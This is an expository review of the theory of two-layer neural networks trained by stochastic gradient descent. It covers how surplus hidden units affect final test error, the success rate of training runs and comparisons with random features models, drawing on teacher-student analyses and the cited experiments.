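# Extra hidden units in two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent: what width does to test error, training success and comparisons between architectures

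## Two-layer networks, stochastic gradient descent and what counts as too many hidden units

A two-layer neural network is a function with adjustable weights. It takes an input of D numbers, forms K weighted sums of them, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and combines the K results using a second set of weights. Each sum and its nonlinear function make up a hidden unit, and the number of hidden units, K, is the network's width. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of setting the weights, takes training examples one or a few at a time, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

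Anyone who builds such a network has to choose the number of hidden units, K, usually without knowing how many the task requires. For decades, statistical theory predicted that too many would hurt performance. In experiments they often did not, and larger networks frequently did better than small ones. Two-layer networks are the simplest networks that have a width, so theorists have used them to study what the extra units do.

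### The network and one training step

Written out, the network is

φ(x) = Σₖ vₖ g(λₖ), with λₖ = wₖ·x / √D,

where the sum runs over the hidden units k = 1, …, K. The vector wₖ holds the D first-layer weights of unit k, and wₖ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Dividing by √D keeps that sum at a moderate size when D is large. The activation function g is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An S-shaped, or sigmoidal, curve is the other common choice. The number vₖ is the second-layer weight on unit k. That makes K(D + 1) weights in all.

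Now take one training example, an input x with label y. The error on it is Δ = φ(x) − y, and one SGD step changes the weights so as to reduce ½Δ²:

wₖ → wₖ − (η/√D) Δ vₖ g′(λₖ) x

vₖ → vₖ − (η/D) Δ g(λₖ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g′ is the slope of g. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) write the step this way in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. The extra factor of 1/D in the second line makes the second layer learn more slowly, so that the training dynamics approach a well-defined limit as D grows.

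For example, let D = 4 and K = 2, with ReLU units, input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and label y = 1. Suppose w₁ = (2, 0, 0, 2), w₂ = (0, −2, 0, 0) and both second-layer weights equal 1. Then λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = −1, so the units output 2 and 0, and the network outputs 2, which is too high by Δ = 1. One step with η = 0.1 lowers every entry of w₁ by 0.05 and lowers v₁ from 1 to 0.95. Unit 2 does not change, because a ReLU with a negative input has zero output and zero slope. After the step, the network outputs 0.95 × 1.9 = 1.805 on the same example.

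### Test error, teachers and fresh samples

We judge a network by its test error, the expected error on new data from the same source, because a small error on the training examples proves little by itself. For a network that outputs a number, test error is usually the average squared difference between the output and the right answer, sometimes halved. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, it is the share of new inputs the network misclassifies.

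Theorists like the teacher-student setup because they know the right answer exactly. An experimenter fixes a two-layer network with M hidden units (the teacher), feeds it random inputs, and records its outputs as labels, often after adding noise of variance σ². A second network with K hidden units (the student) then trains on those labels. Goldt and colleagues measure the student's test error against the teacher's noiseless output, so a perfect copy of the teacher would have zero test error even if its training labels were noisy.

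Training can be online or multi-pass. Online SGD uses new samples at every step, so with one sample per step, the number n of training samples equals the number of steps. The noise in each label affects only one update. Multi-pass training goes over a fixed set of n samples repeatedly, so the network may come to fit every label exactly, including the noise. This is called interpolation.

Reusing training samples and drawing fresh ones can lead to different results after only two gradient steps. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed two such steps on the first layer. They found that, with the right step sizes, the network can pick up relevant directions in a target function that has no linear part if the second step reuses the first step's samples, but not if it uses fresh ones.

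### Two meanings of "overparametrised"

Researchers call a network "overparametrised" either when it has more hidden units than its task needs (K > M, which leaves K − M surplus units) or when it has more parameters than there are training samples. Neither condition implies the other.

An early teacher-student experiment supplies convenient numbers. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, used a teacher with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units. Their students had between 10 and 50 hidden units and trained on 200, 2,000 or 20,000 points. Four of the combinations cover every case:

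| Hidden units K | Samples n | Surplus units | Parameters | More parameters than samples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 0 | 221 | no |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 221 | yes |
| 50 | 20,000 | 40 | 1,101 | no |
| 50 | 200 | 40 | 1,101 | yes |

The student with 10 units and 200 samples has more parameters than samples, even though it is only as wide as its teacher. The student with 50 units has 40 more than it needs to match the teacher, but with 20,000 samples it has 18 samples per parameter.

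Goldt and colleagues prefer to count surplus units because they regard comparing parameters with samples as poorly justified for nonlinear functions. That comparison is also of little use in online SGD, where any run of more than K(D + 1) steps uses more samples than the network has weights. But counting surplus units requires knowing M. The experimenter sets M in a teacher-student experiment and can work it out for a few other artificial tasks, but nobody knows how many hidden units a collection of photographs "needs". Experiments on real images therefore mostly compare parameters with samples.

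### The classical expectation

The older theory also counted parameters. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) showed that a network with W weights must fit about W/ε training examples before one can trust it to have an error rate of ε on new data, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. For 90% accuracy, that is ten examples per weight. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm given fewer than roughly W/ε examples will fail on some distributions of data. This is a worst-case theorem, and data such as handwriting or photographs may be far from the worst case.

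Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, expressed the same worry in statistical terms. If many networks are each trained on a different sample from one source, bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise in the data. Adding hidden units should lower the bias, because the network can express more functions, and raise the variance, because the network also fits chance patterns in its sample more closely. Test error plotted against K should then be U-shaped, with the best width at an intermediate value.

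### Growing the hidden layer

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, looked for the rise in test error at large widths that would complete a U-shaped curve, and found no such rise. They trained networks with a single layer of ReLU units on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 40,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. They used SGD with momentum, made many passes through the data, applied no explicit penalty on large weights, and varied only the number of hidden units.

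On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. More units could not improve the fit, so on the classical account they could only add variance. Yet the test error kept falling as units were added, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the 50,000 training images. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, each hidden unit adds 110 weights, so the 32-unit network had 3,520 weights, and the weights overtook the images at around 455 units. Networks between these two sizes had more units than they needed to fit the training data but fewer weights than training images.

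Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks did better simply because the true rule for real digits needs a great many hidden units. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then relabelled all the data with its predictions. This amounts to a teacher-student setup with real images as inputs, and it puts a known upper limit on M. Students trained on 2,000 of the relabelled images kept improving as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero. Randomly changing 5% of the labels, which gave the larger networks some noise to memorise, produced no significant overfitting either.

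They hypothesised that the cause was implicit regularisation, meaning that among the many weight settings that fit the training data, the optimiser ends up at one that is simple in some sense, perhaps one with small weights. They also asserted, without measuring this, that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would generalise terribly. In one of their checks, batch conjugate gradient descent, which is not stochastic, gave almost identical results, which makes it harder to credit the randomness in SGD.

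### Fitting random labels

Two years later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged the parameter-counting account in a different way in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks without retuning anything. Most of the networks were deep, but one had a single hidden layer of 512 units. It had 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 for each image. At ten examples per weight, it would have needed about twelve million images.

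With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, this network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 50.51% on the test set. With random labels it reached 99.34% on the training set and 10.61% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. The architecture, optimiser and number of images were the same in both cases, so no measure of capacity that depends on those alone can explain the difference in test accuracy.

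They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + D weights can fit any labels on n distinct samples. Their construction projects the inputs onto one direction, chosen so that they land on n distinct points. Each of the n hidden units takes this projection as input and switches on just before a different point. The leftmost point therefore activates one unit, the next point two, and so on, so the output weights can be chosen one at a time from left to right, each making the next label correct.

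These results are of limited use for judging the effect of width, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of hidden units. Their experiment shows that a network with 512 units can memorise, but not what adding another 512 would do. The network also generalised only modestly, with an accuracy of 50.51%. Their best convolutional network, which has a structure suited to images, reached 85.75% without explicit regularisation or data augmentation.

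People still disagree about what the experiment implies. One defence of the classical account is that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects this because SGD also fitted random labels, so the part it can reach is not simple. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) accepts the observations but denies that they are specific to neural networks, and reproduces similar behaviour in simple linear models.

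In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured variance, which was supposed to rise with width but which neither of the two experiments above had measured. They first reread the neural-network experiments of Geman and colleagues and noticed that the measurements did not support the claimed trade-off; Geman and colleagues had blamed the mismatch on poor convergence. Neal and colleagues then trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks at each width on resampled training sets. Bias and variance both fell as width grew, even with only 100 training digits, although the steady fall in bias there depended on tuning the step size for each width. When they split the variance by source, the part due to the choice of training data rose slowly and levelled off. The part due to randomness in training, such as the initial weights, shrank, so some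 of the advantage of wide networks is that separate training runs agree more.

### Random features and the ranking of architectures

Width also matters for a different kind of claim, that one architecture beats another. The usual opponent for a trained two-layer network is the random features model. Its first layer keeps its random initial weights for good, and training adjusts only the output weights. With P random features the output is

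(1/√P) Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(fᵢ·x / √D),

where the fᵢ are fixed random vectors, ψ is a nonlinear function and only the aᵢ change. Training is then just linear regression on P new variables. As *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) recounts, Rahimi and Recht proposed the model in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Theorists now use it as a stand-in for lazy training, in which the first-layer weights barely move. The contrast is with feature learning, in which those weights turn towards the directions that matter for the task. The comparison remains in use: *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) trains random features students alongside its other students.

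A ranking of architectures is their order by test error on a given task with a given amount of data. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) ranked a trained two-layer network and a random features model on an XOR mixture, which has four Gaussian clusters with opposite clusters sharing a label, so that no straight boundary separates the classes. In their simulations with input dimension D = 1,000, the trained network had 10 hidden units and about 10,000 adjustable weights, while the random features model had 2,000 hidden units and 2,000 adjustable weights. The random features model was 200 times as wide but had a fifth as many adjustable weights, so there is no obvious way to say when the two are the same size.

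Four hidden units suffice for this task. Refinetti and colleagues used 10 because, in their tests, the extra units did not change the final error but made more runs converge. That choice is sensible only if these two effects are kept separate, since an average over all runs combines them. Suppose half of all narrow runs get stuck at an error of 25% and the rest reach 5%, while every wide run reaches 5%. The average error is then 15% for narrow networks and 5% for wide ones, even though successful networks of both widths perform equally well. Lawrence and colleagues suspected a similar effect in 1996. When trained on 20,000 points, their student networks with 40 hidden units had lower average error than those with 10, but no network of any width reached zero training error, although that was possible. They expected the advantage of the larger networks to disappear if the smaller ones could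 be trained to the optimum.

Claims about width therefore answer one of three different questions:

- What test error does a run reach if it succeeds, that is, if SGD arrives at one of the good solutions available to the network?
- What share of runs succeed, given that each starts from different random weights and some get stuck?
- Which architecture has the lower test error, and would the order change if the trained network had more hidden units or fewer?

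## How surplus hidden units change the final error when every sample is new

Online SGD uses each sample only once, so the network has no training set to memorise. If the teacher's labels are exact and the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, the student's test error can fall to zero. If the labels are noisy and the learning rate is constant, the test error settles at a positive value because the noise keeps pushing the weights slightly off course. Surplus units can raise that value, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the activation function and on which weights SGD trains.

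### Overlaps instead of weights

A student with K units and D inputs has KD first-layer weights, too many to follow one by one. In the 1990s, physicists found they could follow a few averages instead. Biehl and Schwarze did this for a two-unit student and a one-unit teacher, and Saad and Solla did it for a student and teacher of equal width.

Their method relies on the fact that an input x affects the two networks only through the weighted sums λₖ = wₖ·x/√D in the student and ρₘ = w*ₘ·x/√D in the teacher, where w*ₘ is the weight vector of teacher unit m. Suppose the D inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sum then adds up many small independent contributions, so for large D it follows a Gaussian distribution. This requires the weights to be independent of the current sample, which fresh samples guarantee. Covariances fully determine a set of jointly Gaussian variables with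 mean zero, and here the covariances are the overlaps between weight vectors:

- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ/D, between two student units
- Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·w*ₘ/D, between a student unit and a teacher unit
- Tₗₘ = w*ₗ·w*ₘ/D, between two teacher units

Together with the second-layer weights, these overlaps are the order parameters, and they determine the test error (in this section, half the average squared difference). Take one student unit and one teacher unit, both with an output weight of 1 and the sigmoidal activation g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If T = 1, the test error is

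(1/π) [arcsin(Q/(1 + Q)) + π/6 − 2 arcsin(R/√(2(1 + Q)))].

A student vector as long as the teacher's but perpendicular to it has Q = 1 and R = 0, which gives an error of 1/3. A perfect copy has Q = R = 1, so the three terms cancel and the error is zero. Larger networks have one such arcsine term for every pair of units.

### The equations of motion

The SGD step also gives the rule by which the overlaps change. Multiplying the updated wᵢ by w*ₘ/D gives the new Rᵢₘ, and multiplying two updated student vectors together gives the new Qᵢₖ. Each step changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/D, so it takes about D steps to change it noticeably. Let t be the number of steps divided by D, let δ be the student's output minus the teacher's noiseless output, and let angle brackets denote averages over the Gaussian sums. For large D,

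dRᵢₘ/dt = −η vᵢ ⟨δ g′(λᵢ) ρₘ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = −η vᵢ ⟨δ g′(λᵢ) λₖ⟩ − η vₖ ⟨δ g′(λₖ) λᵢ⟩ + η² vᵢ vₖ ⟨(δ² + σ²) g′(λᵢ) g′(λₖ)⟩

dvᵢ/dt = −η ⟨δ g(λᵢ)⟩

The noise variance σ² appears only in the η² term. Label noise is as often positive as negative, so its direct effect on the overlaps averages to zero. The squared noise has a positive average, so the noise still lengthens the student's weight vectors in random directions.

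Goldt and colleagues proved that these equations describe SGD correctly, under four assumptions:

- The inputs and the label noise are independent Gaussian variables.
- The activation function is bounded, and so are its first and second derivatives.
- The initial overlaps are bounded and not random.
- K, M, σ and the learning rates stay finite as D grows.

For any training time T, the expected distance between the real order parameters and the solution of the equations is at most C(T)/√D throughout the first TD steps, where C(T) does not depend on D. In outline, the proof shows that the average change per step matches the equations up to an error of order D^(−3/2), and that the random part of each change has a variance of order 1/D². Over TD steps, the random parts add up to a variance of order 1/D, so the typical deviation is of order 1/√D. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST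 image, 1/√D is about 0.036. Single simulated runs at that size lie close to the theoretical curves.

The theorem has gaps that matter for questions about width. It does not cover linear and ReLU units, because they are unbounded. It also holds for a fixed T, while the final error is the limit as T goes to infinity. Goldt and colleagues calculate final errors from the fixed points of the equations and check them against simulations. In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) report that their proof fixes several problems in the 2019 proof. It requires only the slope of the activation function to be bounded, not its values, and its error bound grows with width only as log K. However, one of its conditions fails for ReLU networks when two units have parallel weight vectors.

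Solving the equations is also difficult, because the overlaps alone require K² + KM of them. The method therefore suits narrow networks with many inputs. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) extended it to widths that grow in proportion to D by tracking the distribution of the overlaps rather than each one. Their student and teacher have equal widths and their labels are noiseless, so the extension does not yet cover surplus units.

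### A linear example in full

The linear network, with g(z) = z, can be solved by hand. The first case has one student unit and one teacher unit, both with an output weight of 1. Let u = w − w* be the error in the student's weights and E = |u|²/D the squared weight error. On a random input the two outputs differ by u·x/√D, which has variance E, so the test error is E/2.

One SGD step replaces u by u − (η/√D) Δ x, where Δ is the difference u·x/√D minus the label noise. Squaring this and dividing by D gives

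new E = E − (2η/D) Δ (u·x/√D) + (η²/D) Δ² (|x|²/D).

Now average over the input and the noise. The product Δ (u·x/√D) averages to E, because the noise is independent of the input. The square Δ² averages to E + σ², and |x|²/D is close to 1 for large D. Hence

dE/dt = −2ηE + η²(E + σ²).

The first term is the correction that SGD is meant to make, and the second is the disturbance from taking finite steps along noisy gradients. They balance when E = ησ²/(2 − η), so the final test error is

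ησ²/(4 − 2η).

A network of K linear units with output weights of 1 computes (w₁ + … + w_K)·x/√D, so its output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. Every vector receives the same update at each step, so the sum moves K times as far as one vector would. The network is therefore equivalent to a single unit with learning rate ηK, and its final test error is ηKσ²/(4 − 2ηK). This error doesn't depend on the number of teacher units, because a linear teacher of any width also reduces to one vector.

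At η = 0.05, the final error is 0.013σ² for one unit, 0.167σ² for ten and 0.5σ² for twenty. At forty units, ηK reaches 2 and training stops converging. In *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) found that simulations with 784 inputs matched the linear formula. The added units don't let the network compute anything new, so the best width is K = 1 for every teacher.

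### Sigmoidal units with only the first layer trained

A sigmoidal student cannot merge its units into one, and its training goes through distinct stages. Goldt and colleagues first fixed all output weights at 1 in both networks, which physicists call a soft committee machine. The test error drops quickly at first, then stays on a long plateau where every student unit has roughly the same overlap with every teacher unit, so the student does little more than fit a linear approximation to the teacher. Eventually small differences between the student units grow, and each unit aligns with one particular teacher unit. This specialisation sharply reduces the error.

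A student with surplus units has more hidden units than the teacher. With two teacher units and three student units, two of the student units copy the teacher and the weights of the third shrink to almost zero. With five student units, some of the surplus units form pairs with opposite weight vectors, so their outputs cancel. In both cases, the surplus units contribute nothing useful to the output.

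To find the final error, Goldt and colleagues assumed that all the matched units behave alike and that all the surplus units do too. That reduces the equations to eight for any K and M. They then added a little label noise to the perfect solution and worked out where the overlaps settle. The full expression runs to more than two pages, but for a small learning rate it becomes

final error ≈ (σ²η/2π) (K − M + M/√3).

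The formula is a sum over the student's hidden units. Each surplus unit adds σ²η/(2π), which is the error of a single unit trained on pure noise around a target of zero. This is √3 (about 1.7) times as much error as a matched unit adds, because a surplus unit's weights are near zero, where the sigmoidal curve is steepest and transmits the most noise. With two teacher units and η = 0.05, the error is about 0.009σ² for a two-unit student and 0.033σ² for a five-unit student.

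Goldt and colleagues could not do the calculation for ReLU networks, so they simulated them. The final error again grew in proportion to ησ²(K − M), because the student's extra freedom still let noise add to the error. However, ReLU units do not pair off with teacher units in the same way. A group of ReLU units can easily reproduce the sum of a different number of them, and in the simulations all the student units stayed in use.

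### Training the second layer as well

Training the output weights with SGD as well reverses the result for sigmoidal networks, even though it adds K more parameters to a student that already had too many. In simulations with 500 inputs, a two-unit teacher and a learning rate of 0.05, Goldt and colleagues found that the final error fell as they widened the student.

The overlaps of a five-unit student show how this happened. None of its units shut down. Two of them aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and within each group the output weights added up to roughly the teacher's own output weight, v*. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution and interpret it as averaging: the student's output combines several estimates of each teacher unit. For a one-unit teacher and a small learning rate, they derived

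final error ≈ η(σv*)² / (2√3 π K),

which falls as 1/K.

The formula exactly matches the error of a one-unit student with a learning rate of η/K. SGD updates wₖ in steps proportional to vₖ, and when K units share one teacher unit equally, each vₖ is only v*/K, so the steps are smaller by a factor of K. This differs from averaging K independent measurements, which reduces noise because their errors partly cancel. The student's units are not independent in that sense, since they all receive the same noisy label at every step.

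### One formula for the different cases

The same reasoning covers the other networks. Near a solution with zero error, label noise disturbs each unit in proportion to vₖ g′(λₖ), and the gradient corrects the resulting error at a rate that depends on the same product. Balancing the two, as in the linear example, gives for small η

final error ≈ (ησ²/4) Σₖ vₖ² ⟨g′(λₖ)²⟩.

A linear unit has slope 1, which gives ησ²K/4 for K units with output weights of 1. For a sigmoidal unit, the average squared slope is 2/π when its weights are zero and 2/(π√3) when it matches a teacher unit with T = 1. These values reproduce the two sigmoidal results. Apart from differences in slope, the effect of width depends on the sum of the squared output weights.

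| Weights that SGD trains | Activation | Σ vₖ² at the end | Final error as K grows, at fixed η |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, output weights stay at 1 | linear, sigmoidal, ReLU | K | rises |
| First layer, output weights stay at 1/K | linear | 1/K | falls |
| Both layers, one-unit teacher | sigmoidal | v*²/K | falls |
| Both layers, small initial weights | linear, ReLU | does not depend on K | stays flat |

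The last row comes from experiments in which Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of linear and ReLU networks. They suggested that the error stays flat because these networks do not specialise, which rules out the denoising solution. An appendix offers a more specific possible explanation, which is that the effective learning rate in a linear network depends on how the weights divide between the two layers.

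For linear and ReLU units, g(z) equals z g′(z), so each SGD step changes vₖ² and |wₖ|²/D by the same amount, apart from terms in η². Both start small, so they stay nearly equal as they grow. The strength of unit k's contribution to the output, |vₖ| |wₖ|/√D, is therefore about vₖ². Once the units point in the directions that the teacher requires, these contributions must add up to the teacher's output, whose size does not depend on K. So Σ vₖ² does not depend on K either, and the final error stays flat as K grows. A sigmoidal unit cannot trade weight between layers in this way, because rescaling its weight vector changes the shape of its response. It has to copy the teacher's vector at full length and can share only the output weight with other units.

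This also explains why, to the surprise of Goldt and colleagues, linear networks with output weights fixed at 1/K ended with a lower error than networks with both layers trained. The lower-error weights are also a resting point when both layers are trained, but SGD did not reach them from small random weights. At that resting point the first-layer weights are much larger than the output weights, whereas training that starts with the two layers in balance keeps them in balance.

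### What a lower final error costs in samples

All the comparisons so far hold the learning rate η fixed while the width changes. If width acts mainly by changing the effective step size, changing η could have the same effect, with the usual trade-off that smaller steps give a lower final error but take longer to reach it, which in online SGD means using more samples.

For linear networks with fixed output weights, the trade-off between training time and final test error is exact when steps are small. The squared weight error decays as exp(−2ηSt), where S is the sum of the squared output weights, so the training time is proportional to 1/(ηS). The final test error is ησ²S/4, so the product of the two does not depend on the width. Halving the final error, through either a smaller η or smaller output weights, doubles the number of samples needed.

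Goldt and colleagues considered lowering the learning rate for wider students but objected that this would require more data. It does require more data than the same wide network needs at its original learning rate, but not more than a narrow network needs, at least in the linear case. A network of K linear units with output weights of 1 and learning rate η/K follows exactly the same path as a single unit with learning rate η, if both start from the same function and train on the same samples. Goldt and colleagues also tried η = 1/K, which makes the final error of a linear network σ²/2 at every width.

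With sigmoidal units and only the first layer trained, the final error still rises with K when η = 1/K, before levelling off at a value that does not depend on M. The small-η formula gives a rough idea of the size of this rise. If η = c/K for some small c, the error increases from cσ²/(2π√3) at K = M towards cσ²/(2π) for very wide students, a rise of at most 73%. This remaining rise comes from the greater sensitivity of units with near-zero weights, whereas the unlimited growth at fixed η came from the learning rate.

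Fixing the output weights at smaller values also lowers the final error of sigmoidal networks, so training the second layer isn't necessary for the improvement. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, rescaled the student's output by a factor proportional to 1/K and trained only the first layer. All the units then stayed in use, with groups of them copying the same teacher unit, whereas Saad and Solla had found that surplus units decay to zero. With a noisy two-unit teacher and students of two, four and six units, the final error fell roughly as 1/K.

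Richert and colleagues also found that the plateau in training lengthened in proportion to K, though its height did not depend on K. Multiplying the learning rate by K made the learning curves for different widths coincide. By the formula above, this would also cancel the 1/K reduction in final error. At a fixed learning rate, a student with twice as many units ends with about half the error but stays on the plateau for about twice as many samples.

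Veiga and colleagues derived the same exchange more generally, for networks that average their units' outputs, which sets every output weight to 1/K. They let both the learning rate and the width change with D and found that the outcome depends on the ratio η/K:

- If η/K shrinks as D grows, the effect of noise vanishes and the test error tends to zero, even with noisy labels.
- If η/K stays constant, the error settles at a level set by the noise.
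- If η/K grows, noise dominates. The student's overlaps with the teacher stay at their initial values.

In the first case, if η/K shrinks as D^(−a), the residual error shrinks at the same rate and the number of samples used grows as D^(1 + a). Widening the network therefore has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and both use more data. In simulations of an eight-unit student and a four-unit teacher, with η proportional to D^(−1/2), the residual error fell as D grew. The fitted exponents at three noise levels were between −0.46 and −0.50, close to the predicted −0.5.

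### Long plateaus in wide students

The results for the final error also apply only once training has converged, which can take a long time for wide students. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of large sigmoidal students, some stayed for a long time in states where the student units were spread unevenly over the teacher units. The error in these states is only slightly higher than in the denoising solution, so only a weak force pushes the student out of them.

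The final error is proportional to Σ vₖ², so it depends on how the student units divide among the teacher units. Suppose six student units divide between two teacher units, and each group splits its teacher unit's output weight v* equally. With three units per group, Σ vₖ² is v*²(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.67v*². With five in one group and one in the other, it is v*²(1/5 + 1) = 1.2v*². The uneven student has 1.8 times the error, but both errors are also proportional to ησ², which was tiny in these experiments (σ was 0.01). SGD can therefore fail to find the best solution in any realistic training time with only a small increase in absolute error.

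Surplus units might be expected to help with the earlier plateau, before specialisation, since more units mean more chances that one starts out close to a teacher unit. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, calculated how much they help when g(z) = z² and the labels are noiseless. The student divides its summed output by K, and numerical solutions showed that the best learning rate grows in proportion to K. With that scaling, the average fraction by which the loss has fallen after time t on the plateau is

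4ε² (exp(16t/M) − 1) / (1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2)),

where ε is the typical size of the initial overlaps with the teacher and t includes the rescaled learning rate. The student's width K appears only in the denominator. The rate of the exponential depends on the teacher alone.

With M = 3 and ε = 0.01, going from three student units to infinitely many raises the fraction by a factor of 1.6. For an exponential that has to grow more than a thousandfold, that head start shortens the time needed by only about 6% or 7%. The units align independently during this phase, and adding more improves only the random starting point of the best one. Quadratic units differ from sigmoidal ones in several ways, so the size of this speedup may not carry over to sigmoidal networks.

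### How far the results hold up

Goldt and colleagues checked whether their results, particularly the rise in error when only the first layer is trained, depend on the theory's simplifications. The rise disappears without label noise. In simulations with a four-unit teacher and output weights of 1, sigmoidal and ReLU students of every width they tried eventually approached zero error exponentially. Surplus units can still slow the last stage of learning. With the rescaled output of Richert and colleagues, the error of a student with surplus units falls only as 1/t², where t is training time. Units that share a teacher unit can move in opposite directions with almost no effect on their combined output, so the gradients along those directions are very weak.

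Goldt and colleagues found no setting in which weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, improved the final error of a student with surplus units. Weight decay should suit units whose best weights are zero, but it also pulls the matched units away from the teacher's weights. Averaging the gradient over a mini-batch of samples did lower the error, with little further gain beyond about 100 samples per batch, though in online training a batch of 100 also uses 100 times as many samples per step. At every batch size, the best student had exactly as many units as the teacher.

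They next replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images and got the same curve of error against width. The labels still came from a random teacher network, not from the digits in the images. The experiment therefore supports the theory's treatment of inputs but doesn't test whether real labels resemble those of a small network plus independent noise.

The result did change for small training sets. Goldt and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set instead of using new samples, with 784 inputs, a four-unit teacher and output weights of 1. With 39,200 samples, sigmoidal and ReLU students did best at the teacher's width, as in the online theory. With 3,136 samples, they did best when wider than the teacher. Linear students did best with a single unit in both cases. Stopping each run at its lowest test error, instead of training to the end, gave the same dependence on width.

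The smaller set has exactly four samples per input dimension, so a student with four units has as many first-layer weights as there are samples. Every student with surplus units was therefore overparametrised in both senses. With the larger set, a student would have needed more than 50 units to have more first-layer weights than samples. The online equations do not apply once samples repeat, because the weights are then no longer independent of the inputs. Goldt and colleagues offered no theory for this reversal.

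### Whether SGD regularises by itself

Goldt and colleagues concluded that, in their setting, SGD alone does not ensure that surplus units do no harm. This contradicts one strong version of Neyshabur and colleagues' implicit-regularisation hypothesis, which holds that SGD finds a solution where surplus units are harmless whatever the network. Goldt and colleagues used the same algorithm throughout, yet extra units raised the final error, lowered it or left it unchanged, depending on the activation function and which layers they trained. The linear networks are the clearest counterexample, because training the second layer changes the effect of width without enlarging the set of functions the network can compute.

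The conclusion is sound for the strong version of the hypothesis, but the experiments don't fully test the original, which was about which perfect fit to a fixed training set SGD reaches. In online SGD with noisy labels, the final error measures how much the weights jitter around a good solution. At every fixed width, this error shrinks to zero as the learning rate does, provided the student has enough units and enough fresh samples to reach such a solution. The jitter alone doesn't show which perfect fit SGD would reach on a fixed training set.

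SGD can consistently favour particular solutions without affecting test error. In the quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues, a continuous family of weight settings reproduces the teacher exactly, so every member has zero test error. When the learning rate is small, training always ends at the member closest to the initial weights.

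## Why wider networks succeed on more training runs

Goldt and colleagues' formulas give the final error of a run that has found a good solution. Whether a run finds one depends on its random initial weights, and extra hidden units can make success more likely even when they don't change the final error. For the XOR mixture, the probability of success is simple enough to calculate.

### The XOR mixture and its four units

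The mixture takes its name from "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its four Gaussian clusters are centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Points from the clusters at ±μ have the label +1, and those from the clusters at ±ν have the label −1. Noise of variance σ² affects all D coordinates, but only the directions μ and ν carry information about the label.

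If the four centres are known, the best rule is to give each point the label of the nearest one. The boundaries of this rule are two perpendicular lines in the plane of μ and ν, and every centre lies 1/√2 away from both. A point gets the wrong label only if noise carries it across exactly one line, because crossing both puts it in the opposite quadrant, which has the same label. If q is the probability of crossing a given line, the best possible error is therefore 2q(1 − q), or 2.5% at σ² = 0.1.

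Four ReLU units can reproduce this rule exactly. Point one unit at each centre, and give the μ units an output weight of 1 and the ν units an output weight of −1. The network's output is then

g(μ·x) + g(−μ·x) − g(ν·x) − g(−ν·x) = |μ·x| − |ν·x|,

which is positive when the nearest centre is μ or −μ and negative when it is ν or −ν.

This task needs four units (M = 4) if the units have no bias, a trainable constant added to the weighted sum. A ReLU unit that is active at μ has zero output at −μ, so a positive network output at both centres takes two units with positive output weights. A negative network output at ν and −ν takes two more units, with negative output weights.

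### Twenty runs at each width

Refinetti and colleagues trained networks of different widths on this mixture with online SGD and squared error, using D = 800, η = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and no weight decay. They made 20 runs at each width, each with a run time of 10⁵, and counted how many converged to the optimal solution. They measured the classification error of those runs separately.

Extra units made more runs converge but did not change the final error. Nearly all of the remaining error came from points that noise had moved into a neighbouring quadrant, which no number of hidden units can correct.

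Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 86%. The fixed run time also makes it impossible to tell stuck runs from slow ones. Refinetti and colleagues called the effect "implicit acceleration", a term from research on deep networks, but did not fully explain it.

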